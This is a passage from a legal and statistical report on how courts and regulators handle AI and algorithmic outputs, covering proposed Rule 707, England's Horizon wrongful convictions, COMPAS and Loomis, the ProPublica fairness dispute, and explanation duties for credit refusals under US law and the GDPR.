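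A validation study can be misleading if the system was tested in circumstances unlike those of the case. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two strangers in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons. If police compare one suspect with one image, a false match is very unlikely. If they search a million photographs of other people, they should expect about ten false matches. A study of single comparisons would therefore be a poor guide to the search unless somebody multiplied its error rate by the number of photographs.

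These considerations are also relevant to disputes over source code. An opponent who receives information comparable to an expert's disclosure might get test results and an account of the method, but not necessarily the code. The reference to research licences is more demanding, since some vendors don't let outsiders test their products. A judge would have to weigh these points, but the note doesn't make any of them a condition.

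Many AI systems reach results that nobody can explain. Under the draft note, a judge should in most cases find that the party offering such a system has not shown that the system's method is reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show that its error rate is low, for instance through validation studies. The note compares this to the requirement that an expert who relies on experience explain why that experience is a good enough basis for the opinion. A neural network with a strong record could therefore be admissible even if no one could explain why it returned a particular match.

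This is sensible, because a good explanation doesn't make an unreliable method reliable. But the rule's text ordinarily requires an expert "to explain how" the system reliably produced the evidence, so an opponent could insist on a literal explanation that the note would excuse. The note also doesn't define "low." A study that finds no errors in 300 comparisons cannot rule out a false-match rate of nearly 1%. That rate might be tolerable in a dispute over who made a painting, but not when the match is the main evidence in a murder trial.

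A party ordinarily cannot meet the standard without an expert, but the note suggests that convincing validation tests and objective studies might be enough in exceptional circumstances. Someone would still have to tell the judge whether the studies resemble the case, and if the party offering the output has no expert, that work may fall to the opponent.

### The objections

Most people who commented thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much, and the committee dropped it. Other objections concern whether the rule should exist.

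The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Judges might apply Rule 702 to these outputs anyway, but nothing requires them to, and a certificate that satisfies the authentication rules gives them an easy reason not to. A better argument for caution is that a special rule for AI could weaken the general one. If a program falls outside the special rule's definition, its owner may argue that the drafters meant to exempt it from any test of reliability.

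A second group wanted the committee to wait. Written testimony in a packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quotes a commentary that called the committee's examples unlikely, because a party would take a risk by presenting such technical evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already do this, especially in criminal cases. A lack of published rulings would not show that the practice is rare, because most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea. A defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a face-recognition match seldom gets a ruling on whether the match was admissible at trial.

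The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises the concern that the rule, as published, would encourage unreliable evidence. Setting out how to admit AI output without an expert may encourage parties to try it. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* describes the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

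The revision answers much of the foundation's objection, because a party that ordinarily has to produce an expert for the judge saves little by replacing the expert with a program. But once the judge has admitted the output, the party could present it to the jury without the expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial.

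The draft note acknowledges the problem and suggests that the opponent could call an expert, introduce contrary data, or show that the system has given inconsistent answers. It also suggests that the judge should consider warning jurors not to assume that an output is reliable because a machine produced it. Running the program again on slightly different photographs could be very effective if the program identified different people. But that requires access to the program, and a defendant who couldn't afford an expert would have only the judge's warning. Requiring the expert to appear before the jury as well would be simpler. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case, while others thought this too strict for systems with good validation results.

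Commenters also disagreed about whether to borrow Rule 702's requirements or write new ones for AI. New requirements could suit machines better, but courts would then apply different tests to the same program depending on whether an expert presented it, and a party could choose the easier test.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI (*Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming; abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Bellin thinks existing rules already deal adequately with forgeries and with experts who use AI. But no rule would clearly stop a police officer or a victim from telling the jury that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had reached that conclusion, the hearsay rule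 would generally keep it out.

This proposal is attractive because it would make AI statements inadmissible unless the party offering them found an exception, and judges and lawyers already know how the exceptions work. But those exceptions were written for human speakers. A post by Haub Advocacy, a law school blog, gives the example of excited utterances. Courts admit what someone says under the stress of a startling event because the speaker has little time to make up a lie. That reasoning does not apply to an AI system, because it does not get startled.

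Bellin considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI, and some of its exceptions do transfer. Hearsay rules already let one side use the other's own statements against it, so a lender could hardly keep out its own model's score when a customer sues. A residual exception also admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A judge applying it to a face-recognition match would probably ask about testing, error rates and image quality, as under draft Rule 707, but without a list of what to look for. Bellin's approach would therefore work best for the chatbot's opinion of who committed the crime, which no exception seems to fit. With specialised forensic software, judges would still have to do much of the work of assessing reliability.

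Treating every automated output as hearsay would still require someone to decide which machines count as AI, because parties would need an exception for outputs such as a phone's clock or a shop's till receipt.

### The rule's prospects

Rule 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. In May 2026 the committee decided against publishing the revised text and planned to have technology experts and lawyers examine it in the autumn, partly to help decide whether any rule is necessary. The committee met in Boston on 15 October, beginning with a panel on deepfakes. Deepfakes, described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), pose a separate problem of authenticity, which a draft Rule 901(c) covers.

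In May the committee revised the proposal and did not withdraw it, so Bellin's statement that it "did not survive its public comment period" is true only of the text published in 2025. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The revised text would need another round of public comment and then approval from several bodies, including the Supreme Court. On the usual timetable, a draft approved for publication in spring 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Until then, a lawyer who wants a judge to test an AI output offered without an expert has to argue that Rule 702 already applies, or that the judge should exclude the output under the general rule against unfairly prejudicial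 evidence because it is so likely to mislead the jury.

### England's presumption that computers work

From the mid-1980s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that the requirement served little purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which left the opponent to prove that the computer was wrong.

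The Post Office was meanwhile introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu Services. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by about 550 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

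A presumption that a system generally works is a poor guide to the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce a set of accounts every week, and a bug creates a false shortfall in 1 set in 100,000. That makes about five false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 20, then a fifth of the shortfalls are false, even though the system gets 99.999% of accounts right. The errors are concentrated in the cases that reach court because prosecutors choose accounts with shortfalls.

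The presumption is rebuttable, but to rebut it the sub-postmasters needed error logs and records of remote access that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Defendants who ask for source code face the same problem. The repeal of section 69 does not fully explain the wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal's main criticism in *Hamilton* was that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Section 69 also let a party use a signed certificate to prove that a computer was working, and a company that believed in its system, or wanted to protect it, could have signed one. Moving the burden of proof to the party that offers the output helps only if the court then tests that party's claims.

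Another English rule might exclude some AI outputs. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the statement must prove that the information was accurate. This clearly covers a birth date that a clerk typed into a risk tool. Whether it also covers the millions of labelled examples from which a model learned is less clear. Few prosecutors could prove that all those examples were accurate, but if the rule doesn't cover them, it won't exclude outputs that depend on bad training data. The same section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated.

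The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) introduces an article that responds to the ministry's work by examining how the 2003 Act's hearsay rules would apply to a chatbot's opinions. Like the American committee, reformers have to decide which software a new rule should cover. Requiring proof that every till and email server was working would bring back the complaints that led to the repeal of section 69, but a rule limited to AI would not have covered Horizon, which was conventional accounting software.

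### Canada

Canadian federal law falls between section 69 and the English presumption. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a court presumes that an electronic records system is sound only after hearing evidence that could support a finding that the computer was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. The party offering the record must therefore produce some evidence before the other side has to respond. As with Rule 901(b)(9), little evidence is needed, and a computer that works properly can still run an inaccurate model.

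In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Such guidelines advise judges but don't change what a party must prove. Ontario plans to change its rules of court for civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and the text is expected in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

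## Can a defendant contest a risk score?

Reliability tests such as *Daubert* protect defendants at trial, but not always at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that his COMPAS score would fail *Daubert*. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not address the argument because the state's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Loomis had to rely on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and on what he could find out about the score.

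### From answers to a category

COMPAS starts with a 137-item questionnaire, which staff complete from the offender's file and an interview. The *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant, the developer formerly known as Northpointe, explains that most of the items measure needs such as treatment or housing and do not affect the risk score. A formula turns the remaining answers into a raw score. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes the scale for general reoffending as a linear equation, which means that it multiplies each item by a secret weight and adds up the results.

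The software then ranks the raw score against a norm group, a sample of other offenders, and reports which tenth of the group it falls in. In the manual's main norm group of 7,381 people, a raw score of 0.2 falls in the seventh tenth, which COMPAS labels medium risk, while a score just above 0.2 falls in the eighth, which is high risk. Each agency chooses its norm group, so the same answers could be medium risk in one place and high risk in another. The manual warns that if the norm group consists of very violent offenders, a low score for violence doesn't necessarily mean low risk.

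A rank becomes a probability only when somebody follows people with that rank and counts how many reoffend. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, did this for 16,303 people on probation and found that the rearrest rate rose with each step of the scale. Some tools, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), include these frequencies. The VRAG sorts people into bins and gives each bin a probability of future violence, based on a sample of 618 mentally disordered offenders in Ontario, according to *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*.

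### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

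Loomis could see his scores as bar charts and 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 previous arrests, but he could not see how COMPAS calculated the scores. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, that a score based on group data violated his right to an individualised sentence, and that COMPAS should not take gender into account.

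The court rejected all three arguments. It held that he could check the answers and dispute the scores by pointing to other information about himself. Group data was acceptable as one factor among several, and taking gender into account made the predictions more accurate. But a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

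- the developer has kept the weights and calculations secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular updating
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

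These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge cited the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation but later said the sentence would have been the same without it, and the higher court accepted this. A defendant cannot test such a statement. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but only the judge can observe the difference. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

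### Is it enough to see the answers and the score?

A defendant who finds a wrong answer still has to show that it matters. Suppose the report lists 12 arrests and the true number is 9. Correcting the error lowers the raw score by 0.06 if each arrest adds 0.02, or by 0.3 if each adds 0.1. Near the middle of the manual's ten-point scale, each point covers about 0.2 of raw score, so the smaller correction would probably change nothing, while the larger would lower the defendant's score by one or two points. Without the weights, he can't tell the judge which correction applies.

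New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 after a COMPAS assessment that, according to Rebecca Wexler, contained one wrong answer. He could point to the mistake but couldn't find out officially how much it had raised his score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tries to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, suggests that miscalculated scores may be common.

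If all the answers are right, the score is even harder for the defendant to contest. Cen and colleagues point out that no one can tell from one person's answers and score whether the score is high because of something specific to him, because of a pattern in a group he belongs to, or because the tool was built for a different population. To distinguish these explanations, he would need to run the program with altered answers and see how often local people with his score reoffended.

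Wisconsin had some of the necessary data. A draft state report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, compared 17,593 assessments of offenders under supervision and 3,546 of prisoners, all from 2012 and 2013, with the national norm group. The comparison could show whether an offender would rank differently among Wisconsin offenders than in the national group, but not how many offenders with each score reoffended.

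A public formula could also help a defendant contest a score. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If such a formula rated a defendant medium risk and COMPAS rated him high risk, he could ask what accounts for the difference, though *Loomis* does not require anyone to answer.

### ProPublica and the developer

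While the *Loomis* appeal was pending, the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that it obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". For 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, the results were:

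| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, and that unequal error rates naturally resulted from applying the same scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores. In ProPublica's response, the statistician Andrew Gelman said that a score could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's perspective and biased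 from the defendant's.

The two sides were using different denominators, which are easy to confuse. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 (45%) had been rated higher risk. Of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, those same 805 made up 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. ProPublica confused the 45% with the 37% when it wrote in its response that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk "were misclassified", which is the same mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy.

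Because ProPublica published its data, others could find its errors. ProPublica acknowledged one, which affected four defendants, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more important one. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested, but kept them if they had. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one outcome group. But it lowers the overall predictive value, the share of people rated higher-risk who were rearrested, from 61% to about 52%.

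### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is mathematical. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, d the detection rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags N × p × d. For every v people flagged correctly, it flags 1 − v wrongly, so the number of false positives is N × p × d × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives:

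false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d

If v and d are the same for two groups but p is different, the false positive rates must be different. Take two groups of 1,200 people, with a predictive value of 0.6 and a detection rate of 0.65 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of those) | 390 | 234 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 156 |
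| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, but someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. A developer could equalise the false positive rates at 19% and keep 60% of flags correct in both groups, but the score would then detect only 28% of reoffenders in the first group and 65% in the second. If both groups instead had a detection rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 43%, 60% of flags would be correct in the first group and 39% in the second. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or every flag is correct.

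The formula shows that some of the imbalance was unavoidable, but not that all of it was. In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS detected 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white reoffenders. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this effect. A different cut-off would change these figures. The base rates also measure arrests, so if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is an error in the data.

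ProPublica's table also gives the likelihood ratio of a higher-risk rating, 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The rating raises the probability of rearrest from 51% to 63% for a Black defendant and from 39% to 59% for a white one. In both cases it is weak evidence, weaker than a match on blood type A. This weakness may give a defendant a better argument than error rates do, because it concerns how much his own score should count.

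The manual's default is to rank women only against women and men only against men, which removes the difference in their average risk from the result. This is also a problem for the *Loomis* court's reasoning that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both sexes. In Broward County, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for both will overestimate the women's risk.

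### From the group to the individual

In 2007, the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that even a good estimate for a group gives almost no information about one person. If 50 of 100 people in a risk category reoffended, a standard formula would give a 95% interval of about 40% to 60% for the category's true reoffending rate. Hart and colleagues calculated an interval for an individual by using the same formula with a sample size of one. In this example, that interval would run from about 5% to 95%. If that is the margin of error for a defendant's score, courts should not use the score.

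In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) call these arguments seriously mistaken and say they should play no role in the debate. The main problem is the sample size of one. The estimate came from 100 people, and applying it to a new person doesn't change that. The formula also estimates the proportion of a group that reoffends, and for one person that proportion can only be 0 or 1. A probability of 50% already expresses the uncertainty about whether that person will reoffend.

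But a defendant can still object to the precision of his score. The interval from 40% to 60% applies to his estimate too, and it would be wider for a smaller category. The interval also doesn't account for the reference class problem, since another tool might put him in a category with a very different rate. And he may not be able to find the rate. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies, found that 41 of them reported only how well a tool ranked people, not whether it was calibrated.

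### Ewert and the Houston teachers

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged the prison service's use of five tools, including the VRAG, because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known of this concern since 2000. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered record-keeping, not the validity of psychological tests.

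Ewert succeeded because he raised a credible doubt about the tools and the service had done nothing to resolve it. He did not have to prove bias, which would have required outcome data on many Indigenous prisoners that the service was far better placed to collect. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the lack of a Wisconsin study led only to a warning. The remedy in *Ewert* was still limited. The court rejected his constitutional claims and declared that the service had breached its duty, but did not order it to stop using the tools. If the service did the research and found no bias, it could go on using them.

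Secrecy hurt the agency more in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the dispute over Houston's secret teacher scores. The scores compared the test progress of each teacher's students with the Texas average. Because the scores depended on one another, the district had told teachers that it could not correct one without rerunning the whole analysis. The judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but sent their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

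It seems odd that a teacher facing dismissal has a stronger claim to check a score than a defendant facing prison. One explanation is that the district had made the score a ground for dismissal, while the *Loomis* court treated COMPAS as background to a decision the judge would have made anyway. Whether that describes sentencing fairly depends on how judges use scores.

### What judges do with scores

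In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences than they would have without the tool, and those with lower scores got shorter ones, though judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, whose age raised their scores. So scores can affect sentences even when judges are free to ignore them. A judge who says a score made no difference may be right, but an appeals court shouldn't assume so.

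Risk scores have often had a smaller effect on bail. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, but Stevenson found that pretrial releases rose only slightly before judges drifted back towards their old habits. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the case number determined whether judges received a risk assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 of these cases and found little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found signs that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

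*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trial to test whether the assessment made decisions more accurate. A decision counts as a mistake if the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or doesn't impose it on someone who then misbehaves. The assessment did not reduce these mistakes. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made decisions worse.

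Other evidence favours the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90% of bail judges did worse than a tool when they overrode its recommendations, while the rest did better. The studies cover different places and tools, so both results could be true. But judges may also override a score for reasons other than predicted risk. The Virginia judges' leniency to young defendants looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but not if they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. A defendant may therefore do better to argue that the score measures the wrong thing than that it is inaccurate.

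## What reasons must a lender give for a refusal based on a score?

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give its main reasons. Eric Loomis had no similar right to be told which facts had done most to raise his COMPAS score. The lender's duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, and also applies when a lender closes an account, makes its terms worse or refuses to raise a credit limit.

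### The American duty

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision, and it can state its reasons then or explain how to request them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, gives the details in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one with no obvious connection to repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. If an employee reviews applications after the computer has scored them, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. The bureau sets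 no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can list "length of residence" in a notice without saying that the applicant's residence was too short.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries about the applicant's credit were one of them. These factors may not explain the refusal, since a lender might refuse someone with a good credit score because their income is too low. The bureau therefore does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires.

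### One refused applicant

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose Maria applies for a loan from a lender whose pass mark is 200. With invented figures, her scorecard might look like this:

| Factor | Maria's record | Maria's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | Two | 35 | 50 | 70 |
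| Share of card limits used | 85% | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 15 | 35 | 37 |
| Length of credit history | 12 years | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| New credit applications | None | 50 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | | 180 | 205 | 240 |

The bureau describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare Maria's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, and list the factors on which she fell furthest short. These are her card use (25 points short), her time at the address (20) and her late payments (15). Or it can compare her points with the average among all applicants, which puts her late payments first (35 points short), then her card use (30) and her time at the address (22).

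So a lender that lists only two reasons could tell Maria about her address or about her late payments, depending on the method, and comply with the regulation either way. The difference matters to her because she could check her credit report for a late payment that wasn't hers, but she can't do much about having moved eight months ago.

The notice also needn't say how much Maria must improve to pass. Suppose the scorecard gives 35 points for using 60% of one's card limits and 50 points for using 40%. If Maria cut her use from 85% to 60%, she would score 195 and fail again. At 40% she would score 210 and pass. If the notice listed "proportion of card limits used" as a reason, she would know to reduce it but not how low it must be before she reapplies.

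### Models that do not add up points

On a scorecard, each factor's points are the same whatever the rest of the application looks like. In a neural network or a large set of decision trees, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a model estimates these chances of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Long time at address | 4% | 6% |
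| Recent move | 6% | 20% |

Maria has high card use and has recently moved, so the model puts her at 20%. If we start with an applicant who has neither problem and add high card use first, it adds 2 percentage points and the move then adds 14. If we add the move first, it adds 2 and high card use adds 14. A lender could therefore make either factor look seven times as important as the other by choosing the order. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 8 points, which is reasonable, but the most accurate reason is the combination of the two, which a standard list of reasons doesn't include.

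With the scorecard, Maria's points were fixed, and the lender chose only which average to compare her with. With a complex model, the lender usually needs a separate explanation method to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can give different answers for the same refusal. A complex model may also have hundreds of inputs, some with no name an applicant would recognise.

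### The circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that Regulation B applies equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology. A lender's failure to understand its own model is "not a cognizable defense", so a lender that can't give accurate reasons for a model's refusals can't use that model. The bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for some models.

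The bureau's second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the closest match from the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons for withdrawing all 67, mainly that it now wants to issue guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It did not identify a legal error in either circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In July 2026, the text of the 2022 circular on the bureau's website did not mention the withdrawal, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents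 consumers, lists the circular as withdrawn.

Lenders still had to give accurate, specific reasons in August 2026. The circulars mostly applied rules that are in Regulation B and its official interpretation, and those rules still impose this duty. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments concern discrimination claims based on effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the notice rules.

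At the end of 2026, a lender still breaks the law if its explanation method produces the wrong reasons. But an official statement that lenders must validate such methods has been withdrawn, and the bureau has said it is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. States and other federal agencies can still act, and applicants can sue. NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, though judges don't have to follow those documents.

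The 2026 amendments may also make an accurate reason less useful. Courts have said that one purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their refusals. Suppose Maria learns that her recent move counted against her, and that people of her ethnic group move more often. Regulation B used to recognise a discrimination claim based on such an effect, even without proof of intent, but now it expressly does not. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes in October.

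### When is a score itself a decision?

European applicants rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

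SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks. When a woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not have explained a score that SCHUFA had calculated, so accepting this argument from credit agencies would have left many applicants with neither right.

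In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in the SCHUFA case. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

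Many lenders combine an outside score with income, existing debts and an employee's judgement, which makes it less clear whether they draw strongly on the score. An applicant can't easily find out. The distinction in Loomis between considering a score and relying on it raised the same problem, but with lenders, somebody could measure the score's influence by counting how often a lender approves applicants with low scores.

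### What a meaningful explanation contains

The CJEU first ruled on how much an agency must explain in February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good.

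The court held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would do this, but telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough.

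Maria would learn from an explanation of that kind that she would have got the loan if she had been using 40% of her card limits. This is much more useful than the American notice, which could give just the name of the factor. The court suggested this form of explanation but did not require it, so another agency might give a vaguer one and wait for someone to challenge it.

Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret, and the court held that this blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an agency that claims secrecy must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

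This is better for applicants than most of the American rulings on TrueAllele, because the company can't simply withhold the material and a neutral body sees it. But the applicant may never see it. A judge reading a scoring formula in private is unlikely to notice that it penalises a recent move as heavily as a missed payment, whereas an expert working for the applicant might. Disclosure to that expert under a protective order, as the New Jersey court required for the defence expert in *Pickett*, would be more effective, though few people would hire an expert over a €10 phone contract.

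### Article 86 of the AI Act

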